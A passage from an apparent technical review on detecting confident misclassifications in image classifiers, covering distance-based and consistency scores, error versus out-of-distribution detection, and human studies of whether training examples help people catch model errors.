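Confidence responds to only one direction of small change in the representation, so there is plenty of room for a distance to add something. But much of what an ordinary distance measures is already in the confidence. The squared distance between two representations splits into two parts:

$$\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2 = \lVert \text{difference in the removed directions}\rVert^2 + \lVert u-u_i\rVert^2$$

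In the earlier toy network, the first two numbers determine the logits, so their contribution to a distance mostly repeats the confidence. Only the contribution from the third number, which the output layer ignores, can add information, and it helps only if wrong answers tend to lie farther out.

Shin and Kim observed this redundancy. When they used distance alone on ViT-B/16, comparing each picture with its predicted class instead of the whole training set raised the average AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined distance with confidence, the gain shrank to about 0.2 points, and it was about as small in the other networks. Most of the original gain came from separating the classes, which confidence already does.

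Comparing with the predicted class still mattered on ImageNet-A, where distances to that class improved on confidence in every network, while distances to the whole training set made ViT-B/16's ranking worse. Classes whose training pictures had widely scattered remainders also had more errors.

Removing the 512 directions mattered less than the design suggests. In Swin-B, another of the five networks, the combination's AUROC differed by less than 0.001 between removing all 512 directions and removing none. The combination gained 0.008 over confidence there, so most of the gain did not depend on the removal. Shin and Kim explain that leaving the class differences in does no harm because these differences mostly repeat what confidence contributes. Removing them does save storage, because ViT-B/16 then needs 256 numbers per training picture instead of 768.

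The choice of distance matters more. In ViT-B/16, a Gaussian fitted separately to each class's remainders worked as well as the 100th-neighbour distance. In Swin-B, where extreme values were common, the Gaussian had an AUROC of 0.740 on its own, compared with 0.760 for the neighbour distance.

A second score can also make the ranking worse. Shin and Kim used their combination rule with another measure that ignores the predicted class and scores how unusual a representation is. AUROC was lower than with confidence alone in six of eight tests, by as much as 0.027.

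### Pictures typical of the wrong class

On ImageNet-A, the confidence of ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.554, little better than guessing. CANARY raised it only to 0.556. The trust score had an AUROC of 0.420, so it tended to rank wrong predictions above right ones. The AUROCs were higher for ViT-B/16, at 0.684 for confidence and 0.687 for CANARY.

ResNet-50 did poorly partly because of how Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built the collection in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes and deleted any that two ResNet-50 networks could classify. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after this step, and they eventually kept 80. They estimate that people classify about 90% of the final collection correctly.

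Shin and Kim's ResNet-50 has the same architecture but different training, so it gets some of these pictures right. Since similar networks failed on all of them, its right answers are probably close calls and hard to tell from its errors. The figure of 0.554 therefore doesn't apply to ResNet-50 on difficult photographs in general.

Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect some errors, whatever the weight. In these cases the picture looks typical of the wrong class even in the remainder, so it is close to that class's training pictures. The birds in flight that Baldock and colleagues' networks mistook for aeroplanes are likely examples, because their neighbours were aeroplanes at every layer. Shin and Kim argue that such cases are only part of ImageNet-A, since CANARY still improves on confidence there. But its gains in the five networks were between 0.002 and 0.016, so most of the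 ranking mistakes remained.

### A combination that made the ranking worse

Gogulapati found the opposite on CIFAR-10 with a simpler distance. The method rescales each of the representation's 512 numbers by its usual spread, then measures the distance to the mean of the predicted class. A logistic regression, a small model that estimates the probability of an error, combines this distance with confidence and entropy. Confidence and entropy together had an AUROC of 0.924. Adding distance lowered it to 0.881, and distance alone had an AUROC of 0.822.

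The damage was greatest among the predictions that the system would accept first:

| Coverage | Errors accepted using confidence | Errors accepted using distance | Errors accepted using all three signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 48 | 34 |
| 70% | 43 | 157 | 111 |
| 80% | 98 | 269 | 171 |
| 90% | 283 | 461 | 286 |

The way the signals were combined may explain much of this. A logistic regression adds up weighted signals to get the log-odds of an error. Most of the classifier's confidences were close to 1, but a few low ones raised the standard deviation to 0.074. Confidences of 0.999 and 0.9999 are therefore only 0.012 standard deviations apart, which changes the log-odds by less than 0.01 at the fitted weight of 0.767. A difference of one standard deviation in distance changes the log-odds by 0.588. Entropy has a larger weight, but it also varies little among such confident predictions.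 Distance can therefore easily reorder these predictions, even if most of its variation among them is noise. Gogulapati suggests this explanation but did not test it.

CANARY's percentiles spread out the confident predictions. If 40% of the correctly classified validation pictures had a confidence of at most 0.999 and 70% had at most 0.9999, predictions with those confidences would have percentiles of 0.40 and 0.70. Shin and Kim also choose the weight for its effect on AUROC, whereas logistic regression fits probabilities. If the distance is unhelpful, their method can give nearly all the weight to confidence.

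The distances also differ. Gogulapati's uses one mean per class, computed from fewer than 100 pictures, and keeps the directions that separate the classes, while CANARY uses individual neighbours from the full training set. Shin and Kim's results suggest that keeping the class directions would not by itself cause such a large loss, but nobody has tested the two distances with the same network and combination rule.

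There may also have been less to gain on CIFAR-10. When Shin and Kim applied CANARY to two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, distance alone had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.57, and combining it with confidence improved on confidence alone by 0.004 in one network and 0.001 in the other. Gogulapati's result comes from a single training run on ordinary pictures, so it doesn't show how well distance works under a distribution shift.

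A worse ranking also makes it harder to guarantee a low error rate. Gogulapati looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate among accepted predictions below 5%, with a statistical guarantee. With 1,000 labelled pictures to set the threshold, the entropy threshold accepted 84.8% of the test pictures and the three-signal threshold accepted 80.6%. With only 250, the entropy threshold accepted 70.8%, but no threshold on the three-signal score met the guarantee.

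### Altering the picture instead

Another possible source of extra information is whether a prediction survives small changes to the picture. Kalita and Singh made six altered copies of each picture by rotating it 2 degrees, making it slightly brighter, adding faint noise, raising the contrast, blurring it and compressing it. Their consistency score is

$$C = \tfrac12 S + \tfrac12(1-D)$$

where $S$ is the share of copies that keep the original label and $D$ is the average change in confidence. If five of the six copies keep the label and confidence changes by 0.04 on average, the score is 0.90.

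On ordinary pictures, this score was worse than confidence in every family of models. For convolutional networks in which only the output layer was trained on the task, the average AUROC was 0.819 for consistency and 0.876 for confidence. Among predictions with at least 0.90 confidence, the share of copies that kept the label had an AUROC of 0.508, about the same as guessing. The check also took 8 to 15 times as much computing time as a single prediction.

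The mathematics shows why. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the two largest logits, and let $\Delta$ be the list of changes that an alteration makes to the logits. For the label to change, some rival class must gain at least $\gamma$ on the predicted class. The cheapest way to do this is to raise one logit by $\gamma/2$ and lower the other by the same amount, so a change of label requires

$$\gamma \le \sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

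If an image's logits are 7, 2 and 0, the gap between the top two is 5, and the predicted label can't change unless the change in the logits, $\Delta$, has a norm $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ of at least 3.5. The original logits already contain the gap, so consistency can add information only if altering the images moves the logits of right and wrong predictions differently. Among images with similar gaps, the size of this movement separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.515, where chance is 0.5.

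Averaging confidence over altered copies of an image was more useful than measuring how much the predictions for those copies disagreed. For networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, mean confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for ordinary confidence.

Consistency did add information when something had distorted the confidence. On pictures with added noise, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than that of the logit gap. Blurring was especially useful, probably because it removes some of the noise, so a label that changes after blurring may have depended on that noise. Consistency also separated ordinary pictures from adversarial ones, with an AUROC of 0.83 under a weak attack. The AUROC for confidence was only 0.37, because the attack produced wrong answers with very high confidence.

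These gains are hard to use in practice. When Kalita and Singh trained a model on ordinary pictures to combine consistency with confidence, it improved error ranking on noisy pictures by only 0.009. Training on every type of corruption except noise improved it by 0.002. The gain was substantial (0.067) only when the training data included other kinds of noise. An attacker who knew about the consistency check could also make the predictions on the altered copies agree, although few of those attacks still changed the prediction.

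Consistency can miss errors in much the same way as distance. In the retinal scans, a ResNet-18 was right 63% of the time, but on average 91% of its labels stayed the same after an alteration. It recognised only 12% of the scans showing drusen, a type of deposit under the retina, and its wrong answers for those scans were as stable as its other predictions. The uneven mix of classes in the training data was partly responsible. Kalita and Singh reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the bird and cat images from the training data. The network then recognised only 9% of birds and cats, but 82% of its labels for them stayed the same after an alteration.

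### Errors and unfamiliar inputs

Many distance scores were designed to detect inputs that belong to none of the classes, not to detect errors. A handwritten digit is unlike any picture an animal classifier was trained on, but a cat that the classifier mistakes for a dog may look like thousands of its training pictures, so a plain nearest-neighbour distance gives little reason to doubt the answer. This helps explain why that distance had an AUROC of only 0.494 on ViT-B/16. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to find unfamiliar inputs generally did worse at finding errors.

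A classifier's representations can fail to show that an input is unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier that labels an aeroplane with high confidence because the aeroplane happens to have features that distinguish cats from dogs.

A system in use needs to catch both errors and unfamiliar inputs. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, therefore use two thresholds, and accept a prediction only if the input seems familiar and the confidence is high enough. They measured the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all coverages and multiplied by 1,000, and counted every accepted unfamiliar picture as an error. Lower is better:

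| Network and training data | Unfamiliar pictures | Confidence alone | Confidence and nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Similar to the training data | 202 | 197 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Very different | 368 | 335 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Similar to the training data | 241 | 229 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Very different | 98 | 79 |

Nearest neighbours reduced the average by 9% and 19% when the unfamiliar pictures were very different, but by only 3% and 5% when they were similar. Even these figures are optimistic, because the researchers used the test pictures to pick the best pair of thresholds for each coverage, so adding a second score couldn't make the result worse.

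Li, Sha and colleagues ran a fairer test that combined confidence with a different score for unfamiliar inputs, which limits unusually large activations. They set the thresholds using CIFAR-10 pictures as the unfamiliar inputs, then tested them with handwritten digits instead. They measured F1, which balances the share of accepted predictions that are right against the share of familiar pictures that the system accepts and classifies correctly. Adding the second score to confidence raised F1 from 24.4% to 26.0%. Thresholds chosen on the digits themselves would have raised it to 31.9%, so much of the possible benefit depended on knowing what kind of unfamiliar picture to expect.

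## What people conclude from the examples they are shown

People who look at training examples see more than class labels, so the examples may be useful to them even though automatic scores bring only small gains. Examples are useful for high-confidence errors if people catch more of these errors when they see examples as well as the prediction and its confidence. A study needs to measure both the share of wrong predictions that people reject and the share of right ones that they accept, because someone who accepts every prediction has a perfect second rate but catches no errors.

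### Confident errors with and without examples

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) came closest to this test. Its 320 lay participants each judged whether a network's predictions were right for 30 pictures. Of these participants, 161 saw ImageNet photographs and 159 saw photographs of dogs, which the network classified by breed. One group saw the picture, the predicted class and the network's confidence. Another also saw the three nearest training pictures from the predicted class. The remaining groups saw heat maps.

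The researchers selected pictures by confidence, so we can look at predictions with a confidence of at least 0.8 on their own:

| Pictures | Display | Participants | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Confidence | 30 | 92.2% | 43.2% |
| ImageNet | Confidence and examples | 34 | 96.6% | 44.8% |
| Dogs | Confidence | 35 | 86.7% | 25.9% |
| Dogs | Confidence and examples | 31 | 97.5% | 18.8% |

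On ImageNet, the examples made almost no difference to the share of confident errors that people caught. On dogs, the share was 7 points lower with the examples. Each figure in the last column is based on roughly 100 answers, so even that drop could be chance, but there is no sign of a large benefit.

The examples helped people catch more of the ImageNet errors with a confidence below 0.3, raising the share caught from 79% to 89%. On dogs, that share fell from 67% to 56%. Most people know what everyday objects look like and can see that the examples show something else. But they don't know the dog breeds, and the nearest pictures of the wrong breed can look almost identical to the dog in question.

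Over all the pictures, including some adversarial ones, average accuracy on ImageNet was 76.1% with examples and 72.4% without, a difference of about half a standard deviation. On dogs, it was 57.2% with examples and 61.7% without, a statistically significant loss of about 0.4 standard deviations.

A single accuracy figure can hide how many errors people miss. When the researchers reweighted the dog results to match how often each kind of prediction occurs in practice, leaving out the adversarial pictures, the group shown examples had the highest accuracy, 82.9%. Accepting every prediction with a confidence of at least 0.5 would have scored 81.1%. But the model was right with high confidence on about 71% of the dog pictures, and the group with examples did well by accepting those predictions. It caught fewer errors than the confidence-only group at every level of confidence.

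The comparison may understate the effect of examples, because every participant saw three random training pictures of the predicted class before each question. It therefore measures the effect of adding the nearest pictures to random ones. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a similar result from another experiment, in which explanations did not significantly improve people's performance over confidence scores alone.

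### Examples from the predicted class only

If all the examples come from the predicted class, their labels match the prediction whether or not it is correct. The search also picks the members of that class that look most like the new picture, so people see even a wrong prediction beside the examples that best support it.

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) used a display that left out contrary evidence the classifier had found. One of the study's classifiers predicted the most common class among the 20 nearest training pictures. The display showed up to five of the 20, all from the winning class. Pictures from other classes affected only the confidence, which was the winning class's share of the 20. Across the study's 709 submissions, people rejected wrong answers most accurately when the display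 also marked which patches of the new picture matched which patches of the examples. But according to a later paper by some of the same researchers, participants in this study accepted 81.5% of the wrong bird predictions.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested two bird classifiers, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which compare a picture with prototypes, small patches of training pictures. For each classifier, 50 people saw one prediction at a time with its matching prototypes. They believed 73.2% of ProtoPNet's right predictions and 53.6% of its wrong ones. For ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%, so its prototypes hardly helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

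No group judged the predictions without the prototypes, so these figures don't show that the prototypes made people more credulous. Such a group would have had no basis for judging them, because the researchers had hidden the class names to stop people from using what they knew about birds. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticises *HIVE* for hiding the strength of each match, which the classifiers use to make their predictions.

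*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) provides better evidence that examples can make errors more believable. In its two experiments, with 349 people in all, participants who saw similar past cases rated a network's misclassifications as more correct. In a related series of studies, *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) found that explanations affected only how people perceived errors, so the explanations did not offset the harm by increasing trust in right answers.

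Examples from the predicted class can still expose an error if they are typical of the class. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) showed 98 English speakers handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Half of the model's 36 predictions were wrong. One group saw the three nearest digits from the predicted class. The other saw three digits that closely matched the class's median picture in the regions that mattered most for recognising it. These typical digits were less similar to the digit being classified, so a mismatch was easier to see.

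On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the correctness of wrong predictions at 2.83 when shown the nearest digits and 2.49 when shown typical ones, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Their ratings of right predictions were nearly the same, at 4.35 and 4.33. Ford and Keane did not test a group without examples, so even the typical digits may have been no better than showing no examples.

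### Adding examples from the rival classes

Showing what else the picture could be can also make a mismatch visible. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared the two displays using photographs of 200 bird species. Participants saw the picture, the predicted species and five training pictures, but not the model's confidence. For one group, all five training pictures showed the predicted species. For the other, each showed a different one of the model's five most probable species. Half of the predictions were wrong.

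| Display | Participants | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted species only | 33 | 90.99% | 22.28% |
| Five most probable species | 27 | 79.78% | 49.31% |

People caught more than twice as many errors when they saw the rivals, and average accuracy rose from 54.55% to 64.58%. But they also rejected more than twice as many right predictions, 20.22% of them instead of 9.01%. People rejected more predictions overall with the rivals, and a rejection was equally good evidence of an error with either display, since people were about 2.4 or 2.5 times as likely to reject a wrong prediction as a right one.

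The earlier hypothetical system accepted 1,000 confident predictions, of which 20 were wrong. At these rates, people who saw examples from only the predicted class would reject 4 or 5 of the errors and 88 correct predictions. People who also saw examples from the rival classes would reject about 10 errors and 198 correct predictions. If an expert checks every rejected prediction, adding the rival classes would let the expert find about twice as many errors with about twice as many checks, which may well be worthwhile.

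If the person's judgement is final, the second display is harder to justify. It gives higher overall accuracy only when more than about 29% of the predictions are wrong, but the classifier in the study was wrong on 11% of its test pictures. At that error rate, accepting every prediction would be more accurate than relying on either group's judgements.

The study doesn't show how well the display works for high-confidence errors, because the researchers didn't select the errors by confidence. It is also unclear how much the rivals contributed, because the second group saw only one picture of the predicted species instead of five, and this weaker support for the answer may have made them more doubtful.

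*HIVE* included a harder task in which people saw the explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the right one. When the classifier was right, they picked correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. Seeing the alternatives side by side is evidently not enough if people can't tell which resemblance matters.

### Showing where the model has been wrong before

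Examples can also show whether the model classified them correctly. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) showed people the two nearest training examples, each with its true label and the model's prediction. The 26 participants judged either whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or which of five professions a short biography described. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the model's prediction. In this second round, half of the cases came with the two examples and half with a display of how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The model was wrong on 6 of the 16 cases.

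Adding up the counts for the two tasks gives:

| Help | Participant right when the model was right | Participant right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 183 of 260 (70%) | 69 of 156 (44%) |
| Prediction and features | 114 of 130 (88%) | 16 of 78 (21%) |
| Prediction and examples | 114 of 130 (88%) | 34 of 78 (44%) |

Showing people features and showing them examples helped equally when the model was right. When it was wrong, the features led people to accept its errors, while people who saw examples did as well as they had alone. They weren't just copying the neighbours' labels, which would have been right only 60% to 63% of the time, compared with 71% for participants overall.

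The model's record on the neighbours seems to explain much of this. The model was wrong in 78 cases. In 23 of these, it had also been wrong on both neighbours, and participants gave the right answer in 20 of those 23. They gave the right answer in only 14 of the other 55. When the model was right, it had never been wrong on both neighbours, so this signal caused no false alarms.

The result is promising, but the study was small. Most of the participants had a lot of experience with machine learning, and the researchers asked them to think aloud, which may have made them more careful. No group saw the prediction alone or with its confidence. The idea may also be hard to apply to large image networks, which classify nearly all their training pictures correctly and so have few mistakes to show. The neighbours would probably have to come from labelled pictures that the network didn't train on.

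### Rejecting a right answer

People seem to trust a model's correct answer less when they are shown an example it got wrong. Chen and colleagues' study included 42 cases in which the model was right, the participant had at first been wrong, and the display showed examples. Participants stuck with a wrong answer in 6 of 27 cases when the model had been right on both neighbours shown, and in 10 of 15 when it had been wrong on one of them. Some of this gap may reflect a difference in difficulty between the two kinds of case.

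*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) found something similar with a different kind of explanation. A concept bottleneck model first detects named features, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the class from them. In an exploratory analysis of a bird task, wrongly detected features seemed to lead people to reject correct predictions. Letting people correct the features appeared to reduce the problem.

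Attribution methods that often choose examples from the wrong class could therefore routinely lead people to distrust correct answers, as Hanawa and colleagues feared, although neither study tested such methods. People might also learn to ignore the examples, including those that reveal real errors.

The high error rates in these experiments probably made people more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use. Half of the predictions were wrong in the bird and Kannada studies, and 43% were wrong in *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022), an earlier study with Kannada digits. *Play MNIST For Me!* reports that people trust a classifier less once its error rate rises above 4%. Users of a classifier that is nearly always right may therefore reject fewer correct predictions than these participants did, but catch fewer confident errors.

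### What users say they need

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a classifier of dog breeds. The participants saw pictures, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the company should sell the model. When the model had been trained on partly wrong labels, the median ratings were 1 or 2, so people recognised that something was wrong. But they relied mainly on the predicted labels, not on the heat maps. The study did not test training examples, so it does not show whether people would have used them.

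In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who work with machine learning in fields such as health care and human resources. None had heard of training data attribution. People who only used a system found it hard to know how far to trust it, but they generally had little interest in its training data or no time to examine it. Developers were more interested because they often trace errors to faulty data.

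The researchers then surveyed 31 people with experience of developing models. Each saw one misclassified bird and one wrong credit score, and chose which information about the training data would best help them understand the error. They could choose to see between one and ten examples, and the only statistically clear preference was for ten. They disagreed about whether to see the examples that would matter most if removed, if relabelled or if given more weight, and their choice depended on what they suspected had gone wrong. They also wanted explanations to be reliable and stable.

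These developers already knew the prediction was wrong and were looking for the cause, whereas someone using a classifier has to decide whether the prediction is wrong. A display that suits one task may not suit the other. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen limited their display to five examples because they consider ten or more images hard for users to interpret.
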